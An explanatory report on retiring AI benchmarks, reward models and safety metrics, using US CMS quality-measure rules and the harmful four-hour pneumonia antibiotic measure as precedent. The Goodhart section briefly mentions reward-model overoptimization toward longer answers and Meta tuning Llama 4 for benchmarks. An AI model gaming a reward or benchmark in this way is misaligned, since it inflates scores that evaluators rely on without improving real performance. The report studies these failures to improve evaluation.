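# When and how to revise or retire AI benchmarks, reward models and safety metrics

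## What does it mean for a measure to stop tracking its purpose?

AI developers judge their systems largely by numbers. A laboratory tests a new model on thousands of questions and reports the share it answers correctly. It uses another score to guide training, and cites further results to argue that the model is safe to release. Each number stands in for something harder to observe, such as programming skill or unwillingness to help with a crime. A number can track that quality for years and then stop, because the questions leak onto the internet, training raises the score without improving the quality, or every model gets nearly everything right. Someone then has to decide whether to keep the measure, repair it, set it aside or drop it. Hospitals and the agencies that pay them face the same decision over scores for medical care, and they have documented the results much more fully.

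### Five kinds of measure

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI models or track their progress. For example, GSM8K is a set of school math word problems, scored by the percentage of final answers that match the answer key.

A *reward specification* is whatever defines the reward a model is trained to earn. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, the specification determines their scores, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. For a programming model, the specification might be a set of automatic tests that the code must pass, plus a written rubric for readability. A specification can also include a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human or expert judgements and whose score serves as the reward. Developers might show people two answers to the same question, record which one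 they prefer, and fit the reward model to thousands of such choices.

A *safety metric* is a test result used to support a claim that a model is safe enough to train, use or release. The attack success rate is a common example. Testers try to trick the model into producing forbidden material, a practice known as red teaming, and report the share of attempts that work.

A *quality measure* is a defined rate or score for the care that a hospital or clinician gives, often published or tied to payment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, uses hundreds of them. CMS's introductory guide, *Quality Measures* (2022), uses control of high blood pressure as its worked example. The measure is the share of patients aged 18 to 85 with diagnosed high blood pressure whose most recent reading in the period, usually a calendar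 year, was below 140/90. It excludes patients who are in hospice care, on dialysis or pregnant, as well as some groups of frail older people. Each of these choices, including the cut-off, the age range and the use of the last reading rather than the average, can become outdated.

CMS also distinguishes process measures from outcome measures. A process measure records whether clinicians took a step, such as assessing the suicide risk of an adult with major depression. An outcome measure records how the patient fared, such as whether a cancer patient had an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Blood-pressure control falls somewhere between the two, since a lower reading matters mainly because it prevents later strokes and heart attacks. CMS generally prefers outcome measures. A process measure depends on scientific evidence that the step helps patients, and if that evidence proves wrong,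 a hospital can score perfectly without helping them. The same distinction applies in AI, where a rubric that gives credit for writing out a plan measures process and a test of whether the finished program runs measures outcome.

### Validity belongs to a use

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the particular conclusion drawn from it. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of constructs, which are things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or writing quality. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI and describes two threats to validity. The test may cover only part of the construct, or the score may change for reasons unrelated to it, as when a wordy, fluent answer scores higher than its content deserves.

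A score can be valid for one conclusion and nearly useless for another. Suppose testers send the same thousand attack prompts to two models, and 1% succeed against model A and 5% against model B. If the prompts are fair to both, a customer choosing between them can conclude that A is more resistant. Suppose A's developer also cites the 1% as evidence that determined criminals will not get what they want from the model. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The 1% figure is accurate and supports the ranking, but it is weak evidence for the developer's claim.

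Even the ranking depends on those prompts being fair. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, argues that applying the same procedure to both models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. If the testers had spent a month refining their prompts against B, using the same thousand prompts on both models would overstate A's safety relative to B's.

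People use these scores in four main ways, each with different demands. Ranking models requires only the right order, so an error that adds five points to every model's score does no harm. Tracking progress requires the score to mean the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2024, which it won't if the questions have entered the training data in the meantime (contamination). Training demands more because the model changes in response to the score, so the reward has to stay right for answers unlike any its designers saw when they built it. A safety decision usually depends on the absolute level of risk and on rare cases that an average hides, and a falsely reassuring result can do far more harm than a false alarm.

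A measure can therefore fail for one use and still work for another. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) treats retiring a benchmark as a judgement that nobody should trust it in a given context, and recommends separate lists of retired benchmarks for separate contexts. CMS uses its measures for hospitals' own improvement work, for public reporting and for setting payments, and a measure that is fit for improvement work may not be fit for setting payments.

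*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists several kinds of evidence that a score is valid for its use. The tasks should cover the domain, and scores should correlate more strongly with scores on tests of similar things than with scores on tests of different things. If the claim is about how the model behaves after release, scores should predict that behavior. Getting the same result twice is necessary but far from sufficient, because a benchmark can miss the same part of its target every time. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) turns the comparison between similar and different tests into a statistical check on 56 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from psychological testing that infers an underlying ability from right and wrong answers to individual questions, to test whether estimating one ability from two benchmarks with the same label predicts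 models' answers better. If two "reasoning" tests both measure reasoning, results on each should help predict results on the other.

Most benchmark developers offer much less. Bean and colleagues, whose review *EvalSafetyGap* summarises, screened 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 and examined 445 benchmark papers closely. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which describes the same review, more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and slightly under half gave no argument or evidence for validity. Its conclusion that this leaves many benchmarks "largely useless" seems too strong, because a missing argument for validity is not evidence against it, and a loosely defined benchmark may still rank models sensibly. But without a written definition of what a benchmark is meant to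 measure, nobody can tell later whether its score has drifted away from that target.

### Four ways to fail

A measure fails most obviously when its scores no longer distinguish the models or providers it measures. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and evaluators cannot tell them apart statistically; San Joaquin and colleagues give GSM8K as an example. Health agencies call a quality measure "topped out" when nearly all providers score so high that the differences carry no information. Even if the test is sound and a model's score of 97% is accurate, the score may give no reason to prefer that model to another.

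In other cases, the score measures something other than the target. San Joaquin and colleagues describe an anomaly detection test in which most samples are harmless. If 95 out of 100 samples are harmless, a detector that labels everything harmless scores 95% without finding any anomalies. Leaked questions and wrong answer keys cause a similar problem, since the score then reflects memorization or agreement with errors in the key.

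Pursuing a measure can also do harm even when the measure is accurate. A clinic that wants to raise its share of patients with controlled blood pressure could increase an elderly patient's dose until the reading drops below 140. The clinic would correctly count the patient as controlled, but the higher dose could make the patient dizzy and cause a fall. CMS tells measure developers to guard against such effects, including both overuse and underuse of care. The counterpart in AI is overoptimization, which means training a model so hard on a proxy reward that the true goal gets worse while the proxy still rises.

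The last kind of failure occurs when a measure's purpose or the evidence behind it changes, and it can happen even if scores and behaviour stay the same. The Needle-in-a-Haystack test hides one fact in a very long text and checks whether a model can retrieve it. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that many applications now require a model to collect several pieces of information and reason over them. A perfect score at retrieving single facts does not show that a model can do this. In medicine, a process measure that rewards a particular step can stop tracking its purpose overnight if a new trial overturns the reason for that step.

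These failures call for different evidence and different repairs, but they are easy to confuse if you look only at scores. If every model scores 97% on a benchmark, for instance, the models may have learned the skill it tests, or they may have memorised leaked answers.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two laws from the 1970s describe what happens when people act on a number. The better known, Goodhart's law, came out of work at the Bank of England. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, the economist Charles Goodhart recalls estimating how much money the British public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for ending direct controls on lending, because if it held, interest rates alone could limit the growth of money. The new policy began in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for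 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits and was the Bank's chosen main gauge. It continued to hold up well for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen. Critics blamed lax policy for the breakdown, but Goodhart attributed much of it to the change of regime, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive rates. He noticed that much the same had happened in other countries, and that the definition of money their central bank preferred was almost always the one that failed worst.

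Goodhart made that observation in a footnote, which he has described as "jocular", in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the paper as the first to mention the law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) traces it from Goodhart through a rewording by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who made it famous. This version is much more sweeping than the footnote, in which Goodhart described a tendency. Many targets remain usable measures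 for years.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, was arguably the first to describe how a measure stops tracking its purpose. He argued that the more decision-makers rely on a social statistic, the stronger the temptation to falsify it becomes, and the more likely its use is to damage the activity it was supposed to track. One of his examples was a schools experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to particular test questions, so the scores stopped indicating what the children knew and the teaching shifted towards the test.

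Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures that go under Goodhart's name into four variants, according to the mechanism:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses for its noise. The top scorer among a hundred similar models was probably lucky as well as good.
- Extremal: the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values. A wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
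- Causal: an intervention raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then yields longer answers that are no better, in a hypothetical case from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the metric. Meta tuned its Llama 4 model specifically for conversational benchmarks, as San Joaquin and colleagues recount.

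The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact metric, and often mild. Write the metric as M = G + noise, where G is the true goal. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a model that scores two points above average on M is, on average, one point above average on G. The highest scorer is still the one most likely to be best. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds that if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. Agreement between the metric and the goal in the ordinary range, which is what developers can most easily check, therefore does not show whether the two will still agree under hard optimization.

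The two laws also do not cover every failure. Both apply only when someone acts on the measure, but a benchmark can saturate simply because models have improved at the subject, and medical evidence can change without anyone gaming the measure.

### The clinical precedent

Health systems have experienced all of these failures. CMS raises or cuts payments according to quality scores, so hospitals have a financial reason to raise their scores, whether or not care improves. CMS keeps a public inventory that lists each measure's definition, the programmes that use it and its steward, the body responsible for maintaining and defining it. It also has written rules for removing measures. Researchers have studied the harm that some measures did and what happened to care after payers withdrew others.

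AI evaluation has little like this. San Joaquin and colleagues found a lack of guidance on when and how to retire a benchmark. Their own criteria, which they liken to case law, set no thresholds. They also see little incentive for a laboratory to give up a benchmark on which its models score well.

The analogy is limited because hospitals change their habits over months and years, under professional rules, while a training run can search millions of answers in days for the highest-scoring ones. CMS also pays many of the hospitals it measures, so its decision to drop a measure has a force that an AI benchmark developer's decision does not.

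## How do health systems decide that a quality measure should be revised or retired?

Each quality measure used by the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has a developer, the team that writes and tests its definition. The developer reviews whether the measure is still sound, and CMS decides whether a given reporting or payment programme should keep using it. CMS publishes guidance for the developer's reviews but describes it as not prescriptive. Federal regulations govern CMS's own decisions, listing the grounds for removing a measure and usually requiring CMS to invite public comment first.

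### Three kinds of review

CMS's *Measure Maintenance Reviews of Quality Measures* (2022) describes an annual update, a comprehensive reevaluation every three years, and an early maintenance review when evidence is too urgent to wait for either.

The annual update is mostly routine maintenance. Developers specify which patients a measure covers using standard codes that hospitals record for diagnoses, procedures and laboratory tests, and the organisations that maintain those codes revise them often. If a new code is introduced for one form of high blood pressure and the measure's list does not include it, patients with that code drop out of the score, although nobody has edited the measure. The developer looks for such changes, and also reads new research and complaints from clinicians. If these suggest that the definition should change, the developer checks national and regional scores,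 how much they vary, and whether the measure is still valid and reliable. A measure is reliable if repeated measurement of the same care gives the same score.

The comprehensive reevaluation repeats much of the work of building the measure. The developer reviews the clinical guidelines behind the measure and looks for studies that could change practice or show whether care still varies enough to be worth measuring. The developer also collects every year's scores since the measure began, breaks them down by type of provider and group of patients, and usually takes the results to a panel of experts.

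As part of this work, the developer searches published studies and the measure's own data for unintended consequences. For example, the blood-pressure measure excludes some frail older people, so a clinic could raise its score by recording more of its patients as frail. The developer checks how much the use of exclusions varies between providers, which could reveal a clinic that did this.

The developer also reviews the original business case for the measure, which includes a forecast of how scores will change. Under the current guidance, CMS's *Comprehensive Reevaluation*, the developer compares actual performance with the projected rates, states what effect the measure has had, and makes new projections for the next period. Having the original forecast makes it harder to describe whatever happened as a success. Suppose the business case for the blood-pressure measure predicted that control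 would rise from 60% to 75% of patients in three years. If it reached only 62%, either the measure is not changing care or the forecast was too optimistic.

Under CMS's *Continuing Evaluation*, the developer of even a soundly defined measure should show that it still drives significant yearly improvement where care varies or falls short, that collecting the data is only a modest burden, and that the measure is either the only one on its topic or the best. Under the regulations for hospital programmes, however, CMS keeps a measure in use by default unless it removes, suspends or replaces it. Hospitals may therefore have to keep reporting a measure that its developer has failed to justify.

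At a measure's first comprehensive reevaluation, the developer must analyse data from the providers who use it. At later ones, CMS may accept older data and minimal new analysis if the definition has not materially changed and past results were strong. This saves work, but old test results would not reveal whether providers have since learned to raise their scores without improving care, which can happen even when the definition stays the same.

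Many measures also carry an endorsement from an outside organisation that CMS calls its consensus-based entity. To keep the endorsement, a measure must pass that organisation's review every five years, up from three in 2022. The steward must report material changes between reviews. CMS counts a change as material if it affects the measure's concept or logic, the intended meaning of its results, or how well it meets the evaluation criteria. Moving the blood-pressure cut-off from 140 to 130 would almost certainly qualify, but adding a replacement code normally would not.

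An early maintenance review starts when the developer learns of evidence that may have a significant adverse effect on the measure or its use. The developer studies only the aspect of concern and asks experts how serious it is, whether patients could be harmed if the measure stays in use, and how long a revision would take. CMS wants such reviews to be rare because providers need some stability in what they report. If a scheduled review is due within 120 days, the developer can normally address the concern in that review, although a safety concern affects the timing. Anyone may ask the endorsing organisation for an early review at any time if they state the grounds and supply evidence.

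### Five possible outcomes

Each review ends in a recommendation, which CMS calls a disposition. Most of its programmes use five:

- Retain: keep the measure active with its current definition and at most minor changes.
- Revise: update the definition to reflect new information.
- Suspend: stop reporting the measure temporarily. Providers may continue to submit data.
- Remove: drop the measure from one programme. Other programmes and insurers may go on using it.
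- Retire: stop collecting and reporting the measure indefinitely, which applies once no steward owns or maintains it.

In practice, CMS is less careful with these terms. According to Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History*, a list of changes to the Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting (IQR) Program, CMS adopted "removed" in its 2013 rule as the term for a retired measure, so a list of removals does not show which measures CMS still uses in other programmes. For example, the 2019 rule removed measures of infections that patients catch in hospital from the IQR Program, but CMS kept them in a separate programme that cuts payments to hospitals with many such complications.

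CMS also has good reasons to suspend, rather than remove, a measure that it may want again. Its fiscal 2012 rule, published in August 2011, suspended four measures: aspirin on arrival for heart attack patients, two other heart attack drugs, and safe hair removal before surgery. The same rule removed four others, three on advice to stop smoking and one on how quickly pneumonia patients received antibiotics. Nearly all hospitals scored close to 100% on the suspended measures, but CMS did not want to signal that the care no longer mattered, and it kept the option of resuming collection if performance fell. It removed the four suspended measures in its fiscal 2015 rule.

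Once a measure is suspended and hospitals stop submitting the data, CMS cannot use it to see whether performance has fallen, so it needs another source of information, such as an occasional sample of patient records. CMS could avoid this problem by suspending only publication and continuing to collect the data, but that would not save hospitals any work.

CMS can also suspend a measure for reasons unrelated to its design. According to the *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) Final Rule*, CMS suspended a measure of electronic disease reporting for 2025 because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had paused the enrolment of new healthcare organisations. It would have been unfair for clinicians to lose points for not enrolling when they could not.

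### Eight grounds for removal, and a faster route for harm

Hospitals that do not report the IQR measures lose part of their yearly payment increase, so removing one changes what thousands of hospitals must do. CMS wrote its existing retention and removal policies into regulation in the fiscal 2024 rule, according to Quality Reporting Center (2024). The current text, in eCFR's *Payments to Hospitals Under the Prospective Payment Systems*, lists eight factors for CMS to weigh:

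1. Hospitals' performance is so high and unvarying that the measure can no longer support meaningful distinctions or improvements. This is the topped-out factor.
2. The measure does not align with current clinical guidelines or practice.
3. A more broadly applicable measure is available, or one closer in time to the outcomes that patients want.
4. Better performance on the measure does not lead to better outcomes for patients.
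5. Another measure has a stronger association with the desired outcomes.
6. Collecting or publishing the measure has negative unintended consequences other than patient harm.
7. Hospitals cannot feasibly carry out the measure as specified.
8. The costs of the measure outweigh the benefit of continuing to use it.

Several of these criteria can apply to a measure that works well. An accurate and useful hospital measure may still be removed because a better one is available or because collecting the data takes nurses too many hours.

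No factor leads automatically to removal. CMS assesses the benefits of removal case by case, and the regulation assigns no weights to the factors. In its programme for psychiatric hospitals, CMS may keep a measure that meets one or more removal factors if keeping it serves other policy goals, such as the move to electronic reporting, according to a copy of the rule at CustomsMobile. This makes decisions hard to predict, but an automatic rule would discard a measure of essential care as soon as hospitals became good at it, whether or not they would stay good at it.

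CMS handles patient harm separately from the list. If it believes that continued use of a measure raises specific patient safety concerns, it must remove the measure from the IQR programme immediately and promptly tell hospitals and the public why. To remove a measure for any other reason, it must go through rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final rule.

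Under CMS's annual timetable, a fault in a quality measure can take about 17 months to correct. CMS published its proposals for 2027 physician payments on July 16, 2026, and took comments until September 14 (Healthcare Financial Management Association, *Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule for 2027 Summary Part III*, 2026). It issued the final rule on November 4, with most changes due to take effect in January. A fault discovered in August 2026 would have missed the proposals. On the same timetable, CMS would propose a remedy in July 2027 and put it into effect in January 2028.

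Waiting 17 months to remove a measure that encourages dangerous treatment means more injured patients, whereas the same delay for a topped-out measure means wasted paperwork. Hospitals that refuse to follow the dangerous measure in the meantime risk lower scores or payments. Public comment is still valuable, since hospitals may know that CMS has misread the evidence. But because CMS can reinstate a measure it removed by mistake and cannot undo an injury, it has a strong reason to act on suspicion and settle the evidence afterwards. The regulation accordingly requires neither proof of harm nor a minimum number of injured patients, and CMS doesn't have to weigh harm to patients against the measure's other benefits.

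If the underlying clinical practice is hurting patients, directly or through unintended consequences, CMS tells the measure's developer to revise, suspend, remove or retire the measure. If a revision would take too long, the developer should suspend or retire the measure. Updating hospitals' software to a new definition can take months, during which the old one would otherwise stay in force. In past cases, harmful measures were often corrected much more slowly than these rules suggest.

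The rule is slightly weaker for the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which sets payment bonuses and penalties. CMS chooses the program's measures from the IQR set and must publish data on each for at least a year before it counts towards payment. Under CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Measure selection under the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program*, the same eight factors apply, but CMS "may elect" to remove a measure immediately after finding a safety concern, whereas under the IQR rule it "will". If CMS removes the measure, it must publish the specific concern and give notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

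### The topped-out test

Of the eight factors, only topping out has a numerical test. CMS treats a measure as topped out when it meets both of these conditions:

- P<sub>90</sub> − P<sub>75</sub> ≤ 2 × SE
- TCV = SD<sub>truncated</sub> / mean<sub>truncated</sub> ≤ 0.10

P<sub>75</sub>, the 75th percentile, is the score that three quarters of providers do not exceed, and P<sub>90</sub> is the score that nine tenths do not exceed. For measures on which a low score is good, CMS uses the 25th and 10th percentiles instead. SE is the standard error of the full data set. TCV, the truncated coefficient of variation, measures spread relative to the mean. To calculate it, CMS discards the lowest 5% and highest 5% of scores, then divides the standard deviation of the rest (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) by their mean.

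CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) applies the test to measures for dialysis clinics, which clean the blood of people with kidney failure. One measure, Kt/V, is the percentage of patients who receive at least a minimum dose of dialysis. The table compares Kt/V results for 6,101 clinics with an invented measure.

| | Kt/V, dialysis clinics | Invented measure |
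|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| 90th percentile | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Gap between percentiles | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Standard error | 0.084 | 0.6 |
| Twice the standard error | 0.168 | 1.2 |
| Truncated mean | 92.55 | 95 |
| Truncated standard deviation | 3.88 | 4 |
| TCV | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| Topped out? | No | Yes |

Kt/V easily meets the limit on variation but fails the percentile condition because the gap is ten times the limit. The invented measure narrowly meets both conditions. If its standard error were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the limit for the gap would be 1.0 and the measure would not count as topped out.

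The percentile condition compares good providers with very good ones, whereas the TCV covers nearly all providers. CMS's *Analysis of Topped-Out Measures Finalized for the PY 2016 ESRD QIP* (2014) shows why both are useful. Among 169 clinics treating children, the 75th and 90th percentiles for Kt/V were both 100%, so the measure could not separate the best clinics. But a quarter of the clinics scored below about 82%, and the TCV was 0.22, so the measure was not topped out. It could still identify children who were getting too little dialysis.

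The same analysis also shows a weakness in the test. When CMS counted only clinics with at least 11 eligible patients on that measure, the number of clinics fell from 169 to 10. CMS pointed out that having so few clinics produced a large standard error, 2.71. As a result, percentiles 3.5 points apart counted as statistically indistinguishable. The TCV was 0.08, so the measure met both conditions.

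CMS's published figures match the usual standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of all clinics' scores divided by the square root of the number of clinics. Having more clinics therefore makes the limit stricter, even if their scores are equally spread out. The Kt/V measure in the table covered 6,101 clinics. With the same spread of scores and the same percentiles, it would have met the percentile condition if it had covered 59 or fewer.

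A better test of whether two providers differ would use the uncertainty in their own scores. If a clinic has 50 patients, each with a 97% chance of receiving an adequate dose, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. That is larger than the gap between the 75th and 90th percentiles for Kt/V. Those percentiles count as distinguishable under CMS's test, but nobody could reliably tell one such clinic at 96.0% from another at 97.7%.

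Discarding the lowest 5% of scores prevents a few unusual results from deciding whether a measure is topped out, but it can also hide poor care. With 6,101 clinics, it excludes about 305. If those clinics were giving dangerously poor care and the rest were excellent, the measure could be topped out and still be worth keeping to detect the dangerous ones.

The calculation also depends on whether the score counts good or bad outcomes. One dialysis measure counts patients with too much calcium in their blood, and its truncated mean was about 2.2% with a standard deviation of 1.49. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives 0.68, far above the limit. CMS instead uses the share of patients without the problem, 97.8%, which lowers the ratio to about 0.015. This is reasonable, since measures should face the same test whether high or low scores are better, but anyone who applies the formula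 to a measure like this one without reversing the mean will get the opposite result.

### How the clinician programme phases measures out

CMS retires measures more gradually in the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which scores clinicians out of 100 and raises or cuts their Medicare payments by up to 9%. Quality measures make up 30% of the score. In the traditional version of the programme, clinicians choose six measures and can earn up to ten points on each. Under the regulations, a process measure is topped out if the median clinician scores 95% or higher, which is a simpler test than the hospital programmes use.

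CMS set the timetable for topped-out measures in its rules for 2018 and 2019. Once a measure has been topped out for two years in a row, clinicians can earn at most seven points on it. After three years, CMS may propose to remove it in the fourth, with the usual public comment. If average performance is roughly 98% to 100%, the measure is considered extremely topped out, and CMS can propose removing it sooner, in the next annual rule.

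The cap gives clinicians a reason to move to other measures before the old one disappears, but it works badly for specialists who have no suitable alternatives. A doctor who scores 100% on six capped measures gets 42 points out of 60 and so loses 9 points of the final score before any adjustments. In response, CMS's 2025 rules lifted the cap for certain measures in specialties with few measures to choose from.

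For 2026, the special treatment covers 19 measures. CMS gives points for fixed levels of performance, so a clinician's result no longer depends on how others performed. A score of 84% earns one point, 90% earns four, 96% earns seven, 98% earns eight and 100% earns ten. This is fairer to specialists, but it does not restore the measure's lost ability to distinguish between clinicians. For a clinician with 50 eligible patients, a single patient makes the difference between 98% and 100%, and so between eight points and ten.

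The final rule of November 2026 extends this approach. MDinteractive, a company that helps clinicians report to MIPS, lists these changes for 2027:

- The fixed scale will apply to 15 measures, two of which did not have it before. CMS will publish the list on the programme's website instead of in the Federal Register.
- CMS will designate 77 "core" measures. Those subject to the seven-point cap will move to the fixed scale, with a maximum of ten.
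- Most clinicians must report at least one core measure. Small practices are exempt, and others can declare that no core measure applies to them.
- The inventory shrinks from 190 measures to 180, with 20 removals and 10 additions.

CMS will also end the traditional reporting option starting in 2031, two years later than it proposed in July. Clinicians will then choose from smaller sets of measures built around a specialty or condition, unless they report through one of CMS's alternative payment models.

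Of the 20 measures removed, only six had reached the end of the topped-out timetable. Eight duplicated another measure, and three had lost their steward. Of the other three, one was removed because it was a process measure, one because its robustness was doubtful, and one because too few clinicians used it for CMS to set a benchmark. The measures without a steward covered standard drugs for coronary artery disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. CMS dropped them because nobody was maintaining their definitions, so their removal is not evidence that the drugs had become less important or that every patient was getting them.

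CMS is removing some measures because nearly everyone scores well on them, but by lifting the cap it allows full marks on core measures with the same problem. That makes sense if a core measure covers care that CMS wants clinicians to keep providing. But it also gives them less reason to switch to a measure on which they have room to improve.

A more basic objection is that clinicians in MIPS choose which measures they report. Suppose 1,000 surgeons could report a measure. The 200 who know they score about 99% report it, and the other 800, who average 80%, report something else. CMS sees a median of 99% and concludes that the measure is topped out, although most of the surgeons could do much better. The core-measure requirement narrows the choice only slightly, because many clinicians can still pick the core measure on which they score best. Hospitals in the IQR programme have less choice,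 because CMS requires all of them to report most of the programme's measures.

### Oregon's one-page checklist

A retirement policy can be much shorter. Oregon pays bonuses to regional health plans called coordinated care organisations, which serve people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme mainly for people with low incomes. The state committee that chooses the bonus measures adopted Metrics & Scoring Committee's *Measure Retirement Checklist* (2015), a single page with five grounds for retirement:

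- The plans have no further opportunity for meaningful improvement.
- The measure no longer adds meaningful value.
- The clinical guidelines or evidence behind it have changed.
- A national body has retired it or plans to, or it has lost its endorsement or steward.
- The state or the plans can no longer measure it properly, for example because too few patients qualify.

A measure need not meet all five. The committee gives no formula for topping out, but its description includes measures on which performance has stalled below the target, with a clear explanation and no reasonable expectation of further progress. CMS's formula would miss these measures, because their scores could be far below 100% and still vary widely between plans.

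Oregon also lists manipulation as a sign that a measure has lost its value. CMS's eight factors don't include manipulation, although CMS could presumably treat it as an unintended consequence or as a failure to improve outcomes. Oregon can keep monitoring a measure after it stops paying bonuses for it. This avoids much of the problem with suspension, because the state can still see whether scores fall.

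### The 2018 audit of measure validity

Even procedures this thorough do not ensure that the measures in use are valid. The American College of Physicians, the professional society for specialists in internal medicine, did its own check of their validity. *Time Out — Charting a Path for Improving Performance Measurement* (MacLean, Kerr and Qaseem, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2018) reports the results.

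The college's performance measurement committee assessed 86 MIPS measures relevant to outpatient general internal medicine on importance, appropriateness, clinical evidence, the quality of the specification, and feasibility and applicability. Members rated the measures on a nine-point scale, using a modified version of a method from RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, for combining expert judgement with evidence.

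| Committee's verdict | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 32 | 37% |
| Not valid | 30 | 35% |
| Uncertain | 24 | 28% |

Among the 30 measures that the committee rated not valid, it found insufficient evidence for 19.

The college represents doctors whose pay depends on measures like these, so its audit committee was not neutral, and another panel might have drawn the lines elsewhere. The results also cover only one field of medicine and need not hold for surgery or dialysis. Still, CMS was using these measures in a payment programme, and even if the committee was too harsh on half of the 30 it rejected, about one in six of the measures it reviewed would have been invalid. The topped-out test could not have found them, because a measure with poor evidence behind it can still pass that test by producing a wide spread of scores year after year.

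## Which clinical measures harmed care, and how long did correction take?

How long a harmful measure took to correct depended mostly on the kind of evidence against it. After a large trial recorded extra deaths, the organisation responsible for a blood sugar target in diabetes narrowed it within about a year. CMS took five years to drop a rule on antibiotics for pneumonia after doctors warned in print that it would encourage guesswork. Researchers still disagree about whether two other measures, penalties for readmissions and a checklist for sepsis, harmed patients, and CMS was using both in 2026.

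### Antibiotics within four hours

Antibiotics cure bacterial pneumonia, and two large studies of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, suggested that giving them sooner saves lives. *Quality of care, process, and outcomes in elderly patients with pneumonia* (Meehan, Fine and colleagues, 1997) examined about 14,000 hospital records. Patients who received antibiotics within eight hours of arrival had 15% lower odds of dying within 30 days. *Timing of antibiotic administration and outcomes* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) examined a four-hour limit in 13,771 patients who had not taken antibiotics before they arrived. Of those treated within four hours, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. If the timing caused the difference, treatment within four hours would save about one patient in 90.

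That is far from certain, because both studies were observational. They compared patients whom doctors had happened to treat early or late. An 85-year-old who arrives confused, with no cough or fever, tends to get antibiotics late because the pneumonia is hard to recognise, and is also more likely to die. Researchers call this confounding, and they can adjust only for differences that the records contain. The studies also covered only people who turned out to have pneumonia, whereas an emergency doctor doesn't yet know who has it.

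In 2004 CMS cut its standard from eight hours to four. NEJM Clinician calls the change inexplicable, although guidelines from the Infectious Diseases Society of America had recommended four hours the year before. Hospitals began publishing their scores, some insurers tied payments to them, and many hospitals aimed for 90%.

The harm came from how the measure counted patients. NEJM Clinician explains that it covered everyone with a discharge diagnosis of pneumonia, whether or not a doctor had made that diagnosis at admission. Suppose ten breathless patients arrive, and three have pneumonia while the others have heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who immediately gives antibiotics to all ten scores three out of three, while one who waits five hours for test results and then treats only the three with pneumonia scores zero. The seven unnecessary courses of antibiotics don't lower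 the first doctor's score, because the measure excludes patients discharged with a different diagnosis.

Mark Metersky of the University of Connecticut warned about the measure in 2006, after studying the records of 86 Medicare patients with pneumonia. About a fifth of them had arrived with symptoms unclear enough to justify a delay. HCPLive quoted his worry that doctors chasing a perfect score would "shoot first and ask questions later". At the time, he was predicting how doctors would respond to the incentive and had no cases of injured patients to cite.

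Before-and-after studies followed within two years. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in the first half of 2003, before the four-hour guideline, with those admitted in the first half of 2005. Using the same months removes the effect of winter infections. The share treated within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%, but the share whose final diagnosis was still pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%. The number of patients who turned out to have something else rose from about 48 to about 131. Doctors also used more antibiotics per patient. Mortality did not change significantly, although a study of 518 people could easily miss a small change.

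Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 patients at a community hospital over six months before and six months after the limit for a first antibiotic dose dropped from eight hours to four. After the change, the odds that a patient admitted for pneumonia met predefined criteria for the disease were 39% lower. The emergency doctor and the discharging doctor agreed on the diagnosis in 66.9% of cases, down from 74.5%. The average time to the first dose fell only from 167 minutes to 158. That average was already well under four hours before the change, so the shorter limit seems to have made diagnosis at this hospital less accurate while barely speeding up treatment.

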